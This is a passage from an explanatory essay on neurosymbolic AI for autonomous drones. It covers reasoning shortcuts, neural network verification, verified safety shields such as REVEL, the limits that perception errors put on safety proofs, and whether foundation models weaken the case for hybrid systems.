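| With symbol labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| With both | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Labels improved the symbols by 21 points but made the decisions about 3 points worse. The symbols were still far from reliable, partly because the labels were poor. In many images, annotators had marked the conditions for a left turn as absent when they were present. Complete labelling is also unrealistic because 21 yes-or-no symbols have more than two million combinations, although many never occur on a road.

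Some methods need far fewer labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example per symbol as an anchor. According to the overview, a similar method works only if images of the same thing form a distinct cluster inside the network. That is plausible for handwritten digits, but less so for pedestrians, who may be half hidden, far away or in the dark.

Engineers can instead train the network on several tasks that share the same symbols. If the car's training data also included correct decisions under the emergency rule, only 4 of the 27 translations would remain, and "pedestrian" would have its intended meaning in all 4. Adding a third task, stopping only for red lights, would leave only the intended translation. Marconato and colleagues found a similarly large effect with digits. DeepProbLog's F1 for the symbols was 0% when trained only on sums and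 37.6% when trained only on products, but 99.8% when trained on both. This approach requires a second set of labelled decisions, and engineers have to find a task that separates the right symbols. Training the network to tell which of two digits is larger, for instance, can leave shortcuts in place.

Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the image from its symbols and some information about style. This prevents the network from merging different situations but not from swapping them, so 6 of the car's 27 translations would remain. Reconstruction also needs an extra network, and redrawing a street is much harder than redrawing a digit.

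In a harder digit task, the 2023 team trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, so that shortcuts remained even when the digits were processed separately. DeepProbLog's F1 for the symbols was 0.1%, and adding reconstruction, the entropy penalty or some symbol labels alone did not improve it. Labels and the entropy penalty together raised it to 88.0%, and all three raised it to 96.2%. For the semantic loss method, the same three raised F1 to only 47.2%, so a combination that works for one hybrid may not work for another.

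How a system connects network outputs to logic also affects how often it learns shortcuts. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each output to exactly one logical fact and report significantly fewer shortcuts than earlier methods on variants of the digit tasks.

If shortcuts remain, the system should at least be uncertain about the symbols they affect. Many hybrids cannot express this uncertainty properly because they treat symbols as independent. Suppose a network cannot tell whether the reason to stop is a red light or a pedestrian, and gives each a probability of 50%. The program then calculates a 25% chance that neither is present and the car may go. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards confidence in one symbol, even if it is the wrong one.

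A method called bears avoids this by training several networks that learn different shortcuts. One might classify pedestrians as red lights while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Their average is uncertain about both symbols but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. Marconato and colleagues write that 5 to 10 networks are enough, and that the uncertainty helps engineers choose which symbols to label. Using several networks on a drone requires more training and probably more computing during the flight. Agreement between the networks doesn't prove that a symbol is right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

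The overview compares ten remedies. Researchers have tested four, including symbol labels, on the real driving scenes, and none of the four removed every shortcut.

### A hybrid that used a single dot

Richards and colleagues found a shortcut in Pathfinder, the task of deciding whether a dashed line connects two dots. For each 32-by-32-pixel image, the neural network in their hybrid system estimated 1,024 facts about where the dots were and 1,984 facts about which neighbouring pixels were connected. A program was supposed to follow the connections from one dot to the other.

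The researchers plotted these facts over the images and found that the facts had little to do with the actual dots and lines. The network had built a small circuit in the same place for every image, and it switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. In effect, the network had solved the task itself and used the program only to output the result.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy lost under attack |
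|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Hybrid keeping one proof | 72.7% | 97.1% |
| Hybrid keeping three proofs | 73.4% | 99.0% |

After the attack, the plain network was right about 21% of the time and the hybrids about 1 or 2%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if the two answers are equally common, so the attacker reversed most of the answers in all three models.

The researchers link the hybrids' greater weakness to the shortcut. They may be right, but the experiment does not establish this because it included no hybrid with correctly grounded symbols. The plain network also makes a single yes-or-no choice, so relying on one dot does not obviously explain the difference. A task can also allow shortcuts without making a hybrid fragile. When the same researchers had hybrids count 3s and 4s, swapping the two digits would never have changed the count, yet those hybrids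 resisted attacks better than the plain network.

The hybrid's symbolic layer made the fault visible. Richards and colleagues regard this as a key advantage, and a plain network indeed has no map of dots to compare with the image. But someone still had to make the comparison, because the accuracy did not reveal it. The earlier Scallop study had used the same task without reporting the fault. Richards and colleagues left the repair to future work.

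This shortcut was also unusually easy to spot because the same dot appeared in the same wrong place in every image. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights would be harder to catch, because it would still be right to stop. Its log would read "stopped: red light", and an engineer would notice the error only by checking the log against the video. A short check could miss a fault that affects only cyclists at night.

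An assurance case for a hybrid therefore needs a separate claim that each safety-relevant symbol matches the world, with labelled test images as evidence. If the network sets "pedestrian" to true in all of 300 independent images that contain a pedestrian, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of pedestrians in images of that kind. They also need images without pedestrians, to check that the network doesn't set the symbol to true every time.

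## Is a hybrid easier to prove safe than an end-to-end network?

A hybrid's planner and rules are usually easier to prove safe than a neural network, but it is less clear that a complete hybrid is easier to prove safe than an end-to-end network. The hybrid's proof still depends on its vision network's output, and engineers can put a similar proven check around an end-to-end network.

### Verifying a network

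A test shows what a network does on one input. Verification proves that the network gives an allowed output for every input in a set, even if the set is infinite. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the problem as

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs, and ψ is the condition that the output has to meet. Verification tools search X for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If a tool can show that there is none, it has proved the condition.

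Most research concerns local robustness. For example, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a van by at most 1% in each pixel, and the condition is that the network still classifies each one as a van. The proof covers infinitely many images, but they all look almost the same, so it doesn't cover the same van seen from behind.

ReLU networks are hard to verify because each ReLU node is active for some inputs and outputs zero for others. Once the active nodes are known, the rest is a linear problem that a standard solver can handle. But a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

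Tools avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and so bounds z between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. The method therefore can't prove that z stays below 3, although it does. A more precise method, CROWN, tracks how each value depends on the original inputs and gets the exact range here.

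If the bounds are too loose, a tool can split the problem, for instance into one case where a particular node is active and one where it is inactive, and calculate new bounds for each. Enough splitting settles the question in principle, but it may take too long. Large networks also run into memory limits. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, the weights of a single layer with 262,144 nodes took about 4 GB, but verification needed almost 27 GB.

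### What the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

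These are some of the winning tool's results:

| Network | Parameters | Condition | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | Output stays near a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
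| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excludes images that were easy to verify.

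Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that it is better, because the designers of these problems had also removed the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would rarely lose points. The organisers counted ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect. They hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

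Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. The competition included such networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 3% of its range, the standard version classified 57% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and robust for only 35%. With changes of up to 0.8%, the figures were 84% and 66%.

The taxiing controller comes closest to an end-to-end drone, because it steers from camera images. Its designers attached it to a second network that generates an image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The tools then had to cover ranges of four numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. So tools can verify a network that steers directly from images, but the proof covers only images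 that the generator can produce. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, point out that it remains uncertain whether such generators are valid substitutes for the real environment.

Some hybrids use language models to write programs or rules, and proofs about these models cover much less. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so a proof about all of them is feasible only if the set has structure that a tool can exploit. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified circuit, a small part of a network that performs one task, in a model the size of GPT-2, but the proof covers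 only a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifying a transformer with only 265,000 parameters took about 54 seconds per input.

### A network with a verified program beside it

The Information Innovation Office cited a system called REVEL to show that hybrids can be verifiable. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which learns control tasks, such as steering around an obstacle, by trial and error. REVEL guarantees that even its early attempts are safe.

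The researchers could not verify the network itself. The tools of the time failed to verify a single network from their tasks within half an hour, and REVEL would have had to repeat the verification throughout training. It therefore combines three things: a neural network f, a simple program g called the shield, and a set of safe states φ. A proof about the shield establishes that φ contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves φ while the shield is in control. In each state s, REVEL then acts as follows:

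h(s) = f(s) if every possible result of f(s) lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise

Suppose a drone must stay at least two metres from a wall and makes one decision per second, and that wind can push it up to half a metre between decisions. The shield always moves the drone half a metre away from the wall, which cancels out the strongest wind, so φ can be all positions at least two metres from the wall. When the drone is four metres away, the network outputs a move one metre closer. In the worst case the drone ends up 2.5 metres away, so the check allows the move. At three metres, the same move could take the drone to 1.5 metres, so the shield takes over.

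This shield is safe but too cautious, because the drone could simply hover if it is at least 2.5 metres away. REVEL improves its shield during training by repeating these steps:

1. **Copy.** The network learns to imitate the current shield.
2. **Neural update.** Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network. The check and the shield stay in place, so the drone remains safe while it experiments.
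3. **Projection.** REVEL looks for a new shield that behaves as much like the improved system as possible. Shields consist of simple linear formulas, each for one region of states. REVEL splits a region in two and adjusts the formula for each part, always staying within a range of formulas that it has proved safe. Here it might split the positions at 2.5 metres and learn to hover beyond that distance.
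4. **Proof.** REVEL calculates a set that includes every state the new shield could lead to, and confirms that none of them is unsafe. This also gives it a new φ.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks against DDPG, a standard learning method, and CPO, a method designed for safer learning. Both DDPG and CPO broke safety rules during training in eight of the ten tasks. In a cruise control task, DDPG averaged 4 violations per run and CPO averaged 673. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks, so its guarantee did little to reduce performance.

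The guarantee required a lot of computing time. In eight tasks, shields took up between 74 and 97% of REVEL's training time. The slowest task needed almost eight hours for the shields and a little over an hour for the network. The tasks were also small, and the controller received the state of the system as numbers, not camera images.

The office described REVEL as remaining "crash-free" in an unknown environment, but the proof assumes that the real environment stays within a worst-case model, which the researchers built by hand for each task. A drone with the shield in the example could hit the wall if the wind pushed it by a metre instead of half a metre.

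The office also emphasised that the learned policy is a small program that people can read and verify. In REVEL, that program is the backup, and the network makes every decision that passes the check. Nobody has proved anything about the network. REVEL is therefore good evidence for verified shields, but less evidence that a readable program can replace a network.

Since 2020, it has also become less necessary to avoid verifying the network. Two tools directly solved all 80 problems about the stability of the competition's quadrotor controller, which is a small network.

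### Verifying a network and its rules together

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas et al., 2025) verifies the network and the rules of probabilistic hybrids, such as DeepProbLog, as a single system. It converts the logic program into additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaches these to the end of the network. An ordinary verification tool can then treat the result as one larger network.

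In their driving example, one network estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and another network chooses between braking and accelerating. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that it obeys this rule is

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

The tool has to prove that p stays above 0.5 for every small change to the image. Suppose such changes could raise the probability of a red light to 0.3 and of a car in front to 0.2, while the probability of braking varies between 0.1 and 0.3 and that of accelerating between 0.7 and 0.9. Interval bound propagation combines the worst value of each and gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.492, so it can't certify the image. But the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1, so they can't both be at their lowest. The true minimum is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8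 = 0.604, which is above 0.5.

In the worst case, adding rules makes verification harder than verifying the network alone. Manginas and colleagues prove that calculating exact bounds from the logical rules is NP^#P-hard. For n symbols, a tool may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of the highest and lowest probabilities and solve a difficult counting problem for each. Converting the rules to arithmetic in advance lets the tool do the difficult counting only once, but it may still have to try all 2ⁿ combinations. The researchers therefore use interval bound propagation for the whole system, which is fast but may fail to prove something true.

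On sums of handwritten digits, their method certified almost as many results as a slower one that handled the rules exactly. When each pixel could change by at most 0.001, both methods certified 90.6% of sums of two digits. For sums of five digits, their method certified 76.7% and the exact method 78.3%. With changes ten times larger, the exact method did not finish a single sum of five digits in 72 hours.

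The decline from two digits to five comes almost entirely from the vision network. If a tool can certify 95.2% of individual digits, it can certify all five in 0.952⁵ = 78% of sums, which matches the exact result.

The researchers also applied their method to real dashboard camera images, using two networks with six layers each. Verification took only about 0.09 seconds per image, but it succeeded only for extremely small changes:

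| Largest change to each pixel | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004. No image passed when the allowed change was a quarter of that. The bounds were too loose to rule out the car breaking the rule after such a change, but this does not show that it would. Tighter bounds, or networks trained to be easier to verify, would probably do better. Handling the rules exactly gave nearly identical results, so the difficulty lay in the networks.

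Even a successful certificate establishes only that the two networks' outputs are consistent with each other, so the car could still drive through a red light. If one network misses the light and the other accelerates the car, the formula gives p = 1, because accelerating breaks no rule when the system detects no red light.

Verification of this kind works better without images. One of the competition's benchmarks combines a network that predicts settings for an electricity grid with physical equations that calculate how far those settings would exceed the grid's limits. The inputs are at most about 400 numbers. In 62 of the 69 problems, α,β-CROWN proved that any violation stays within the tolerance, and in 6 it found counterexamples.

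Chiatti and colleagues say that scaling such assurances to complex real-world systems is an open challenge. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* calls end-to-end verification of robots and similar machines computationally intractable, and recommends proving a guarantee for each component under stated assumptions, then combining the guarantees. For a drone's planner, the main assumption is that the drone's perception is correct.

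### How the proof depends on perception

In the wall example, the check stops the drone from moving one metre closer when it is three metres away. If the vision network reports four metres instead of three, the check allows the move, and the drone may end up 1.5 metres from the wall. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the reported distance is correct.

A small error rate adds up over a mission. Suppose that a five-minute mission involves 300 decisions, and that perception is right 99.9% of the time, independently for each decision. It is then right throughout the mission with a probability of

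0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

So in about one mission in four, the planner's proof depends on a false assumption at least once. For perception to be right throughout 99% of missions, the error rate per decision would have to be 1 − 0.99^(1/300), or about 0.003% (one error in 30,000 decisions). To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 90,000 independent test decisions without an error.

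Real errors are rarely independent. If they came in runs of ten, the same average error rate of 0.1% would leave about 97% of missions without an error. But the drone would be wrong for ten seconds at a time, which is harder to correct than a single bad frame. Many errors also don't affect safety. Mistaking a van for a skip can ruin the search, but the drone will still fly around the van.

Engineers can design the check to tolerate small errors. If distance estimates are never wrong by more than half a metre, engineers can add half a metre to the safety margin. The drone may then make its one-metre approach only if the estimated distance is at least 4 metres, instead of 3.5. The proof holds despite the errors, but the drone has less room to manoeuvre.

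Nobody can guarantee such a limit for a camera in all conditions, so Geng and colleagues use recorded runs to estimate a limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence, then use that limit in a proof about the vehicle's motion. The simplest way to cover a whole mission is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of steps. For a 1% risk over 300 steps, each step needs a limit that holds with 99.997% confidence, which takes at least 29,999 recorded runs. The resulting limit is often so wide that the proof is useless.

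The researchers get narrower limits by estimating them separately for different states of the vehicle, since a camera image may be blurred at high speed but sharp at low speed. They tested this on a car that has to climb a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors. In both cases, they could predict the vehicle's possible positions much more precisely than by varying the limits only over time. The guarantee still assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones.

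This approach requires a component that outputs a measurable quantity, such as a distance, and most hybrids have one. An end-to-end network that turns images into steering commands does not have to represent distance in a readable form, so engineers have nothing to compare with the true distance. Hybrids get this advantage from separating perception from control, which designers can also do without symbolic reasoning. The car on the hill, for example, had a neural controller.

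A separate component also has to output symbols that correspond to the right things. If a hybrid learns its symbols only from final decisions, it may learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it reaches correct decisions using symbols with the wrong meanings. A proof about the symbol "pedestrian" may then not apply to actual pedestrians.

### Would a filter around an end-to-end network do as well?

Engineers can protect an end-to-end network of any size without verifying it, in much the same way as REVEL. A separate component estimates the distance to obstacles, a proven check blocks any command that could bring the drone too close, and a simple controller takes over when necessary. As with the hybrid, the drone is guaranteed to keep its distance as long as the distance estimates and the model of its motion are right.

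Such a filter is symbolic. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (Acharya, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025) includes filters based on aviation rules in its survey of neurosymbolic methods. By that definition, the filtered network is also a hybrid, so the comparison is between a filter and the deep integration that DARPA asked for. If both offer a similar guarantee, deep integration has to bring some other benefit. The Information Innovation Office's complaints about existing systems suggest that it could bring fewer interruptions from fallbacks and easier repair.

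Anderson and colleagues also trained a version of REVEL that kept its original shield throughout, which makes it a network inside a fixed filter. The full system performed better on four of the ten tasks, and much better on two of those. On one obstacle course, the route with the fixed shield had a clear bend where the shield took over, while the full system's route was smooth. In the cruise control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed earlier than necessary.

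There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. The network learns nothing useful from actions the shield chooses, so frequent interventions slow learning. The upper bound on how far REVEL's shields fall short of the best possible program rises with the share of decisions the shield makes.

This is reasonable evidence that a filter works better if it adapts to the network. The main results compare overall performance rather than the number of interventions, so they do not measure fallbacks. The fixed shield was also the deliberately simple one from which training started. Engineers who planned to rely on a fixed filter would presumably design a better one, which might close some of the gap.

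Perception problems would cause many of a drone's fallbacks with either design. If a monitor stops the drone whenever tree shadows make the camera image ambiguous, it will stop a hybrid as often as an end-to-end network with the same camera and monitor. To stop less often, the hybrid would need to use its background knowledge to resolve the ambiguity, for example by checking a map.

A direct test would run both systems on the same missions, with the same perception and filter, and count how often the filter intervenes. Suppose that in a five-minute mission it interrupts the end-to-end network 12 times and the hybrid 3 times, and that each interruption lasts five seconds. The network would lose a minute of search time and the hybrid 15 seconds. A difference of that size would be a strong argument for the hybrid, even if neither system ever hit anything.

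How easy a system is to repair depends on where the fault is:

- **The safety limit is wrong.** If the drone should stay three metres from obstacles instead of two, engineers can change the number in either system and redo the proof. Neither design has an advantage.
- **The drone makes poor decisions.** Suppose that it keeps returning to streets it has already searched. Engineers can correct a rule in the hybrid's planner, but they would probably have to retrain the end-to-end network. This is where a hybrid should have the clearest advantage.
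- **The drone misidentifies what it sees.** If it mistakes white vans for skips, engineers have to retrain or otherwise repair a vision network in both cases.

Correcting a rule does not always correct the behaviour. In Bortolotti and colleagues' ambulance test, the hybrids made worse decisions after getting a new rule, largely because their symbols did not match the scene. The test measures how well systems adapt to a new rule, which is only part of repair. A full comparison would also count the hours of work, the new faults, and the time needed to redo the proof.

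### Evidence from operation

Engineers can also judge a system by its record in use. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles its driverless cars had driven by June 2026 and found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Such a crash record also reflects how well the car perceives its surroundings, whereas a proof about the planner has to assume that perception is correct. If a car hits a cyclist it failed to see, the crash counts, whichever component was at fault. But the company did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it considered comparable.

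The record is also less informative about very rare events. Even if a fleet had caused no deaths in 270 million miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the average on American roads. The RAND Corporation's estimate of 11 billion test miles reflects the same problem.

A system that performs well on average can still fail in unusual situations. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had driven into a construction closure. Waymo says this caused no collisions or injuries. The rule "do not enter a closed road" is easy to write, but a car can follow it only if it recognises that the road is closed.

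Waymo's record doesn't clearly favour hybrids or end-to-end networks, because its system is not a pure example of either. According to Waymo's public descriptions, the system relies heavily on learned models, including for planning, but also uses detailed maps, explicit representations of objects and roads, and separate checks on the planned route. The crash figures don't show how much each of these contributes, but they do show that it is possible to gather strong evidence of a system's safety without a proof that covers all of its behaviour.

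It would be hard to build a record like Waymo's for a military drone. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, their record represents more than 13 million hours of driving. A unit that flies ten five-minute missions a day collects about 300 hours a year, and last year's flights can be a poor guide to the next one if an enemy has learned how the drone behaves. Proofs are more valuable in that situation, provided their assumptions about perception still hold.

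## Do better foundation models weaken the case for hybrids?

Better foundation models weaken some arguments for hybrids and strengthen others. These large, broadly trained networks have learned much of the background knowledge that DARPA wanted to supply through symbols. But they can also write rules and proofs, which should make a hybrid easier to build and assure.

### How DARPA's forecasts have fared

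In 2022 the Information Innovation Office thought the industry could not sustain its move to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, because training them took too much data and computing power. But models kept growing, and by 2025, according to Velasquez and colleagues, Google's Gemini Ultra had more than a trillion parameters and had cost an estimated $191 million to train. As a forecast of when growth would stop, the office's claim was wrong, or at least several years early.

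Velasquez and colleagues still call the trend unsustainable. They point out that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, while a human brain, running on about 20 watts, uses 3.15 megawatt-hours in 18 years. Training GPT-3 therefore took about 400 times as much energy. However, a company can train a model once and then copy it. If 1,000 drones used the same model, each drone's share of the training energy would be about 1.3 megawatt-hours, less than half of what the brain uses in 18 years.

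The office's other complaint was that large models don't suit military users, who have little data and limited access to data centres. This has held up better, though only for the largest models. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which a drone could carry. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes, so the drone would probably need a radio link to a data centre, which an enemy could jam. The shortage of training data matters less than it did, because a military developer can start from a model someone else has trained.

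The office also believed that neither machine learning nor symbolic reasoning could carry out the reconnaissance mission alone. Its figure of 60% for recognising objects is hard to check because it was a projection that assumed training data from exercises and artificial scenes, and the office did not tie it to a public test. The figure of 30 to 40% for recognising activities came from a public benchmark, ActivityNet, which consists of ordinary online videos. Even a much higher score today would not show that a model can interpret a street from the air.

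The closest recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, foundation models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. Zhu and colleagues started with one that failed more than half of its simulated tasks when conditions changed. π0 failed about two thirds of its attempts at Duggan and colleagues' three-block puzzle. The learned search drone in *SearchWorld* succeeded in less than a quarter of its searches.

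None of these tests was an ANSR mission, and there is no known published result for an end-to-end network on one. The success rates are far too low for a drone that has to work unaided, so nobody has refuted the office's position. Hybrids are also unproven on an ANSR mission. NEUSIS, a hybrid, missed more than a third of its targets in a much easier mission.

### The case for general learned models

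The best-known argument against hand-built structure is computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". As Velasquez and colleagues summarise it, general methods that benefit from more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject.

*Large Language Models* (2023) explains that building human understanding into a system helps when data and computing power are scarce. As they become plentiful, the advantage disappears and can even become a disadvantage, because progress then depends on how fast people can write the knowledge down. DARPA's own example of Cyc fits this explanation well.

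Some of the evidence on hybrids fits this view too. In Bortolotti and colleagues' ambulance test, a plain network that used the foundation model CLIP handled the emergency rule better than either hybrid, although it had no written rules. Broad training apparently helped it identify what was in the picture more accurately. A hybrid could also use CLIP, so the result is stronger evidence for good perception than against rules.

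Learned world models are a more direct challenge to ANSR's reasoning. The office had argued that networks fail partly because they have no model of the mechanisms behind their data, so a drone loses track of a van that passes behind a tree. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes an approach by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that addresses this without explicit equations. The network learns to predict how a scene will develop, but only the features that matter for a decision. The drone's network might predict where the van will reappear but not how each leaf will move.

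Sifakis, a computer scientist who helped invent model checking, accepts that such models are valuable but doesn't think they are enough. A world model can predict that the drone will find the van sooner if it crosses the school's airspace, but it can't determine whether the drone is allowed to. That seems right, though a short list of prohibitions around a learned system would settle that question, and this is much less than the deep integration DARPA asked for.

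How far the bitter lesson applies to the drone depends on whether its data are scarce. Deng and Li (2025) argue in *How large language models need symbolism* that scaling works only where data are abundant, although they do not claim that it has reached its limit. Pictures of vans are abundant, but few show vans under camouflage netting in a smoke-filled city. In Monash University's experiments, classifiers trained for the task improved the results more than newer vision networks did, so task-specific data were still necessary despite general progress in vision.

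Another part of Deng and Li's argument is now outdated. They wrote in August 2025 that language models often fail at the long chains of reasoning that new discoveries require. A year later, a team of Claude models had written a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. The theorem was not new, but a proof of that length is strong evidence that learned models can sustain a long argument.

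### The case for built-in structure

Velasquez and colleagues reply that symbols could make much of the scale unnecessary. They argue on theoretical grounds that neural networks learn efficiently where the function they are learning changes smoothly, but need huge amounts of data or parameters where it changes abruptly. A hybrid could use small networks for the smooth parts and symbolic computation for the abrupt ones.

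For example, a van's appearance changes gradually as the drone flies around it, which suits a network. But the drone's permission to fly ends abruptly at the edge of the keep-out zone around the school. A network would need many examples from both sides of that edge to learn where it is, whereas a rule needs only the edge's coordinates.

This is a proposal and not a tested theory, so the paper's case rests mainly on examples of small hybrids that did well:

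- One system predicts how an off-road vehicle will move by combining networks with the physical laws of conservation. It matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters.
- Ctrl-G pairs a language model of 7 billion parameters with a 2-billion-parameter probabilistic model that enforces logical constraints on the text. Human judges rated its output over 30% better than that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
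- A model 100 times smaller than GPT-3 surpassed it in common-sense reasoning, after researchers had used GPT-3 to generate a graph of common-sense facts.

The vehicle example is impressive and the most relevant to a drone. It also fits the pattern in the digit experiments, where hybrids did best when somebody knew the exact rule. The laws of motion are known, but no comparable laws describe what a van looks like. The two language examples compare hybrids with models that were already old by 2026. Those hybrids also needed a large model to begin with, as Velasquez and colleagues acknowledge, so they show how to shrink a large model, not how to do without one.

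*REASON* (2026) likewise reports that small hybrids match or beat much larger language models on reasoning, mathematics and question answering. These tasks start from text, however, so the results don't cover the step from pixels to symbols. The paper adds that models trained to reason at length may need hundreds or thousands of queries for one decision, which is too slow for a drone that has to avoid a wall. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs, citing large models' persistent difficulties with reliable symbolic reasoning.

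Sifakis's objection is about assurance more than ability. He calls the bet that reasoning will emerge from scale a "technically unfounded gamble", and writes that critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which AI components can't currently guarantee alone. The Fermat proof makes the first remark look too strong, but the second is harder to dismiss. To demonstrate that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need

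−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 300 million hours

without a failure, or about 34,000 years. That is more than 20 times as much driving as Waymo's whole record.

The same arithmetic applies to a hybrid, because its vision network is also an AI component. Redundancy could help. If a camera system and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, the probability that both miss it in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. In thick smoke, however, they would probably fail together. Redundancy requires separate components but not symbolic reasoning, so it supports the modular designs that Sifakis prefers but does not show whether those modules should contain rules.

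In their RAIL principles (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning) of August 2026, Chiatti and colleagues argue instead that hybrids have already succeeded. They count AlphaGo, AlphaProof and language models that run code as hybrids. In AlphaGo, a network proposes moves while explicit rules exclude illegal ones. A user can change the rules, but the system can't explain why it chose a particular move. A search drone built this way would reliably obey a new keep-out zone, but its operator still wouldn't know why it searched one street before another.

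The comparison has limits, because AlphaGo receives the exact position of every stone, while a drone has to work out where things are from its sensors. Chiatti and colleagues also cite theoretical results that networks which generalise by similarity of meaning inevitably suffer from forgetting and false recall. They conclude that symbolic assurance will remain essential. That may be true, but a network's unavoidable errors also get into the facts it passes to the symbolic part.

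### How the two sides have merged

If a language model that calls a calculator is a hybrid, many achievements of scaling are also achievements of hybrids. For the Fermat proof, sceptics can credit the large models that wrote it, and proponents can credit Lean, the symbolic program that checked it. Velasquez and colleagues describe scale and symbols as complementary, even though their title calls neurosymbolic AI an "antithesis" to scaling laws. The two sides still disagree about how much structure engineers still have to design and where it should go.

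ANSR's teams already use foundation models in their hybrid systems. SRI bases TrinityNS partly on foundation models, and its search drone uses a vision-language model to identify the attributes of cars. In NEUSIS, a language model writes the program that looks for each target.

This changes the argument about Cyc. The office thought that nobody could write down enough common sense by hand, and the bitter lesson rests on the assumption that the need for human effort will eventually hold back any system built on written knowledge. But people no longer have to do the writing. Amazon's COSMO system uses language models to turn records of customers' behaviour into a graph of common-sense facts about products and their uses. In a few seconds, a language model could also list reasons why a van might be under a tarpaulin. Some would be wrong or irrelevant, and engineers would need a way to find those.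 Still, checking a list is much less work than compiling one, and a readable list is easier to check than a network's weights.

Symbolic tools can also help train the foundation model. In one method that Velasquez and colleagues describe, engineers write formal specifications, the model generates several responses, and a model checker counts how many specifications each response satisfies. These counts determine the responses' ranking, which serves as a reward for further training. Suppose the specifications for a flight plan are to avoid the school, keep enough battery to return, and stay at least two metres from every mapped obstacle. A plan that meets all three specifications ranks above one that runs out of battery, and the model gradually learns to write higher-ranked plans.

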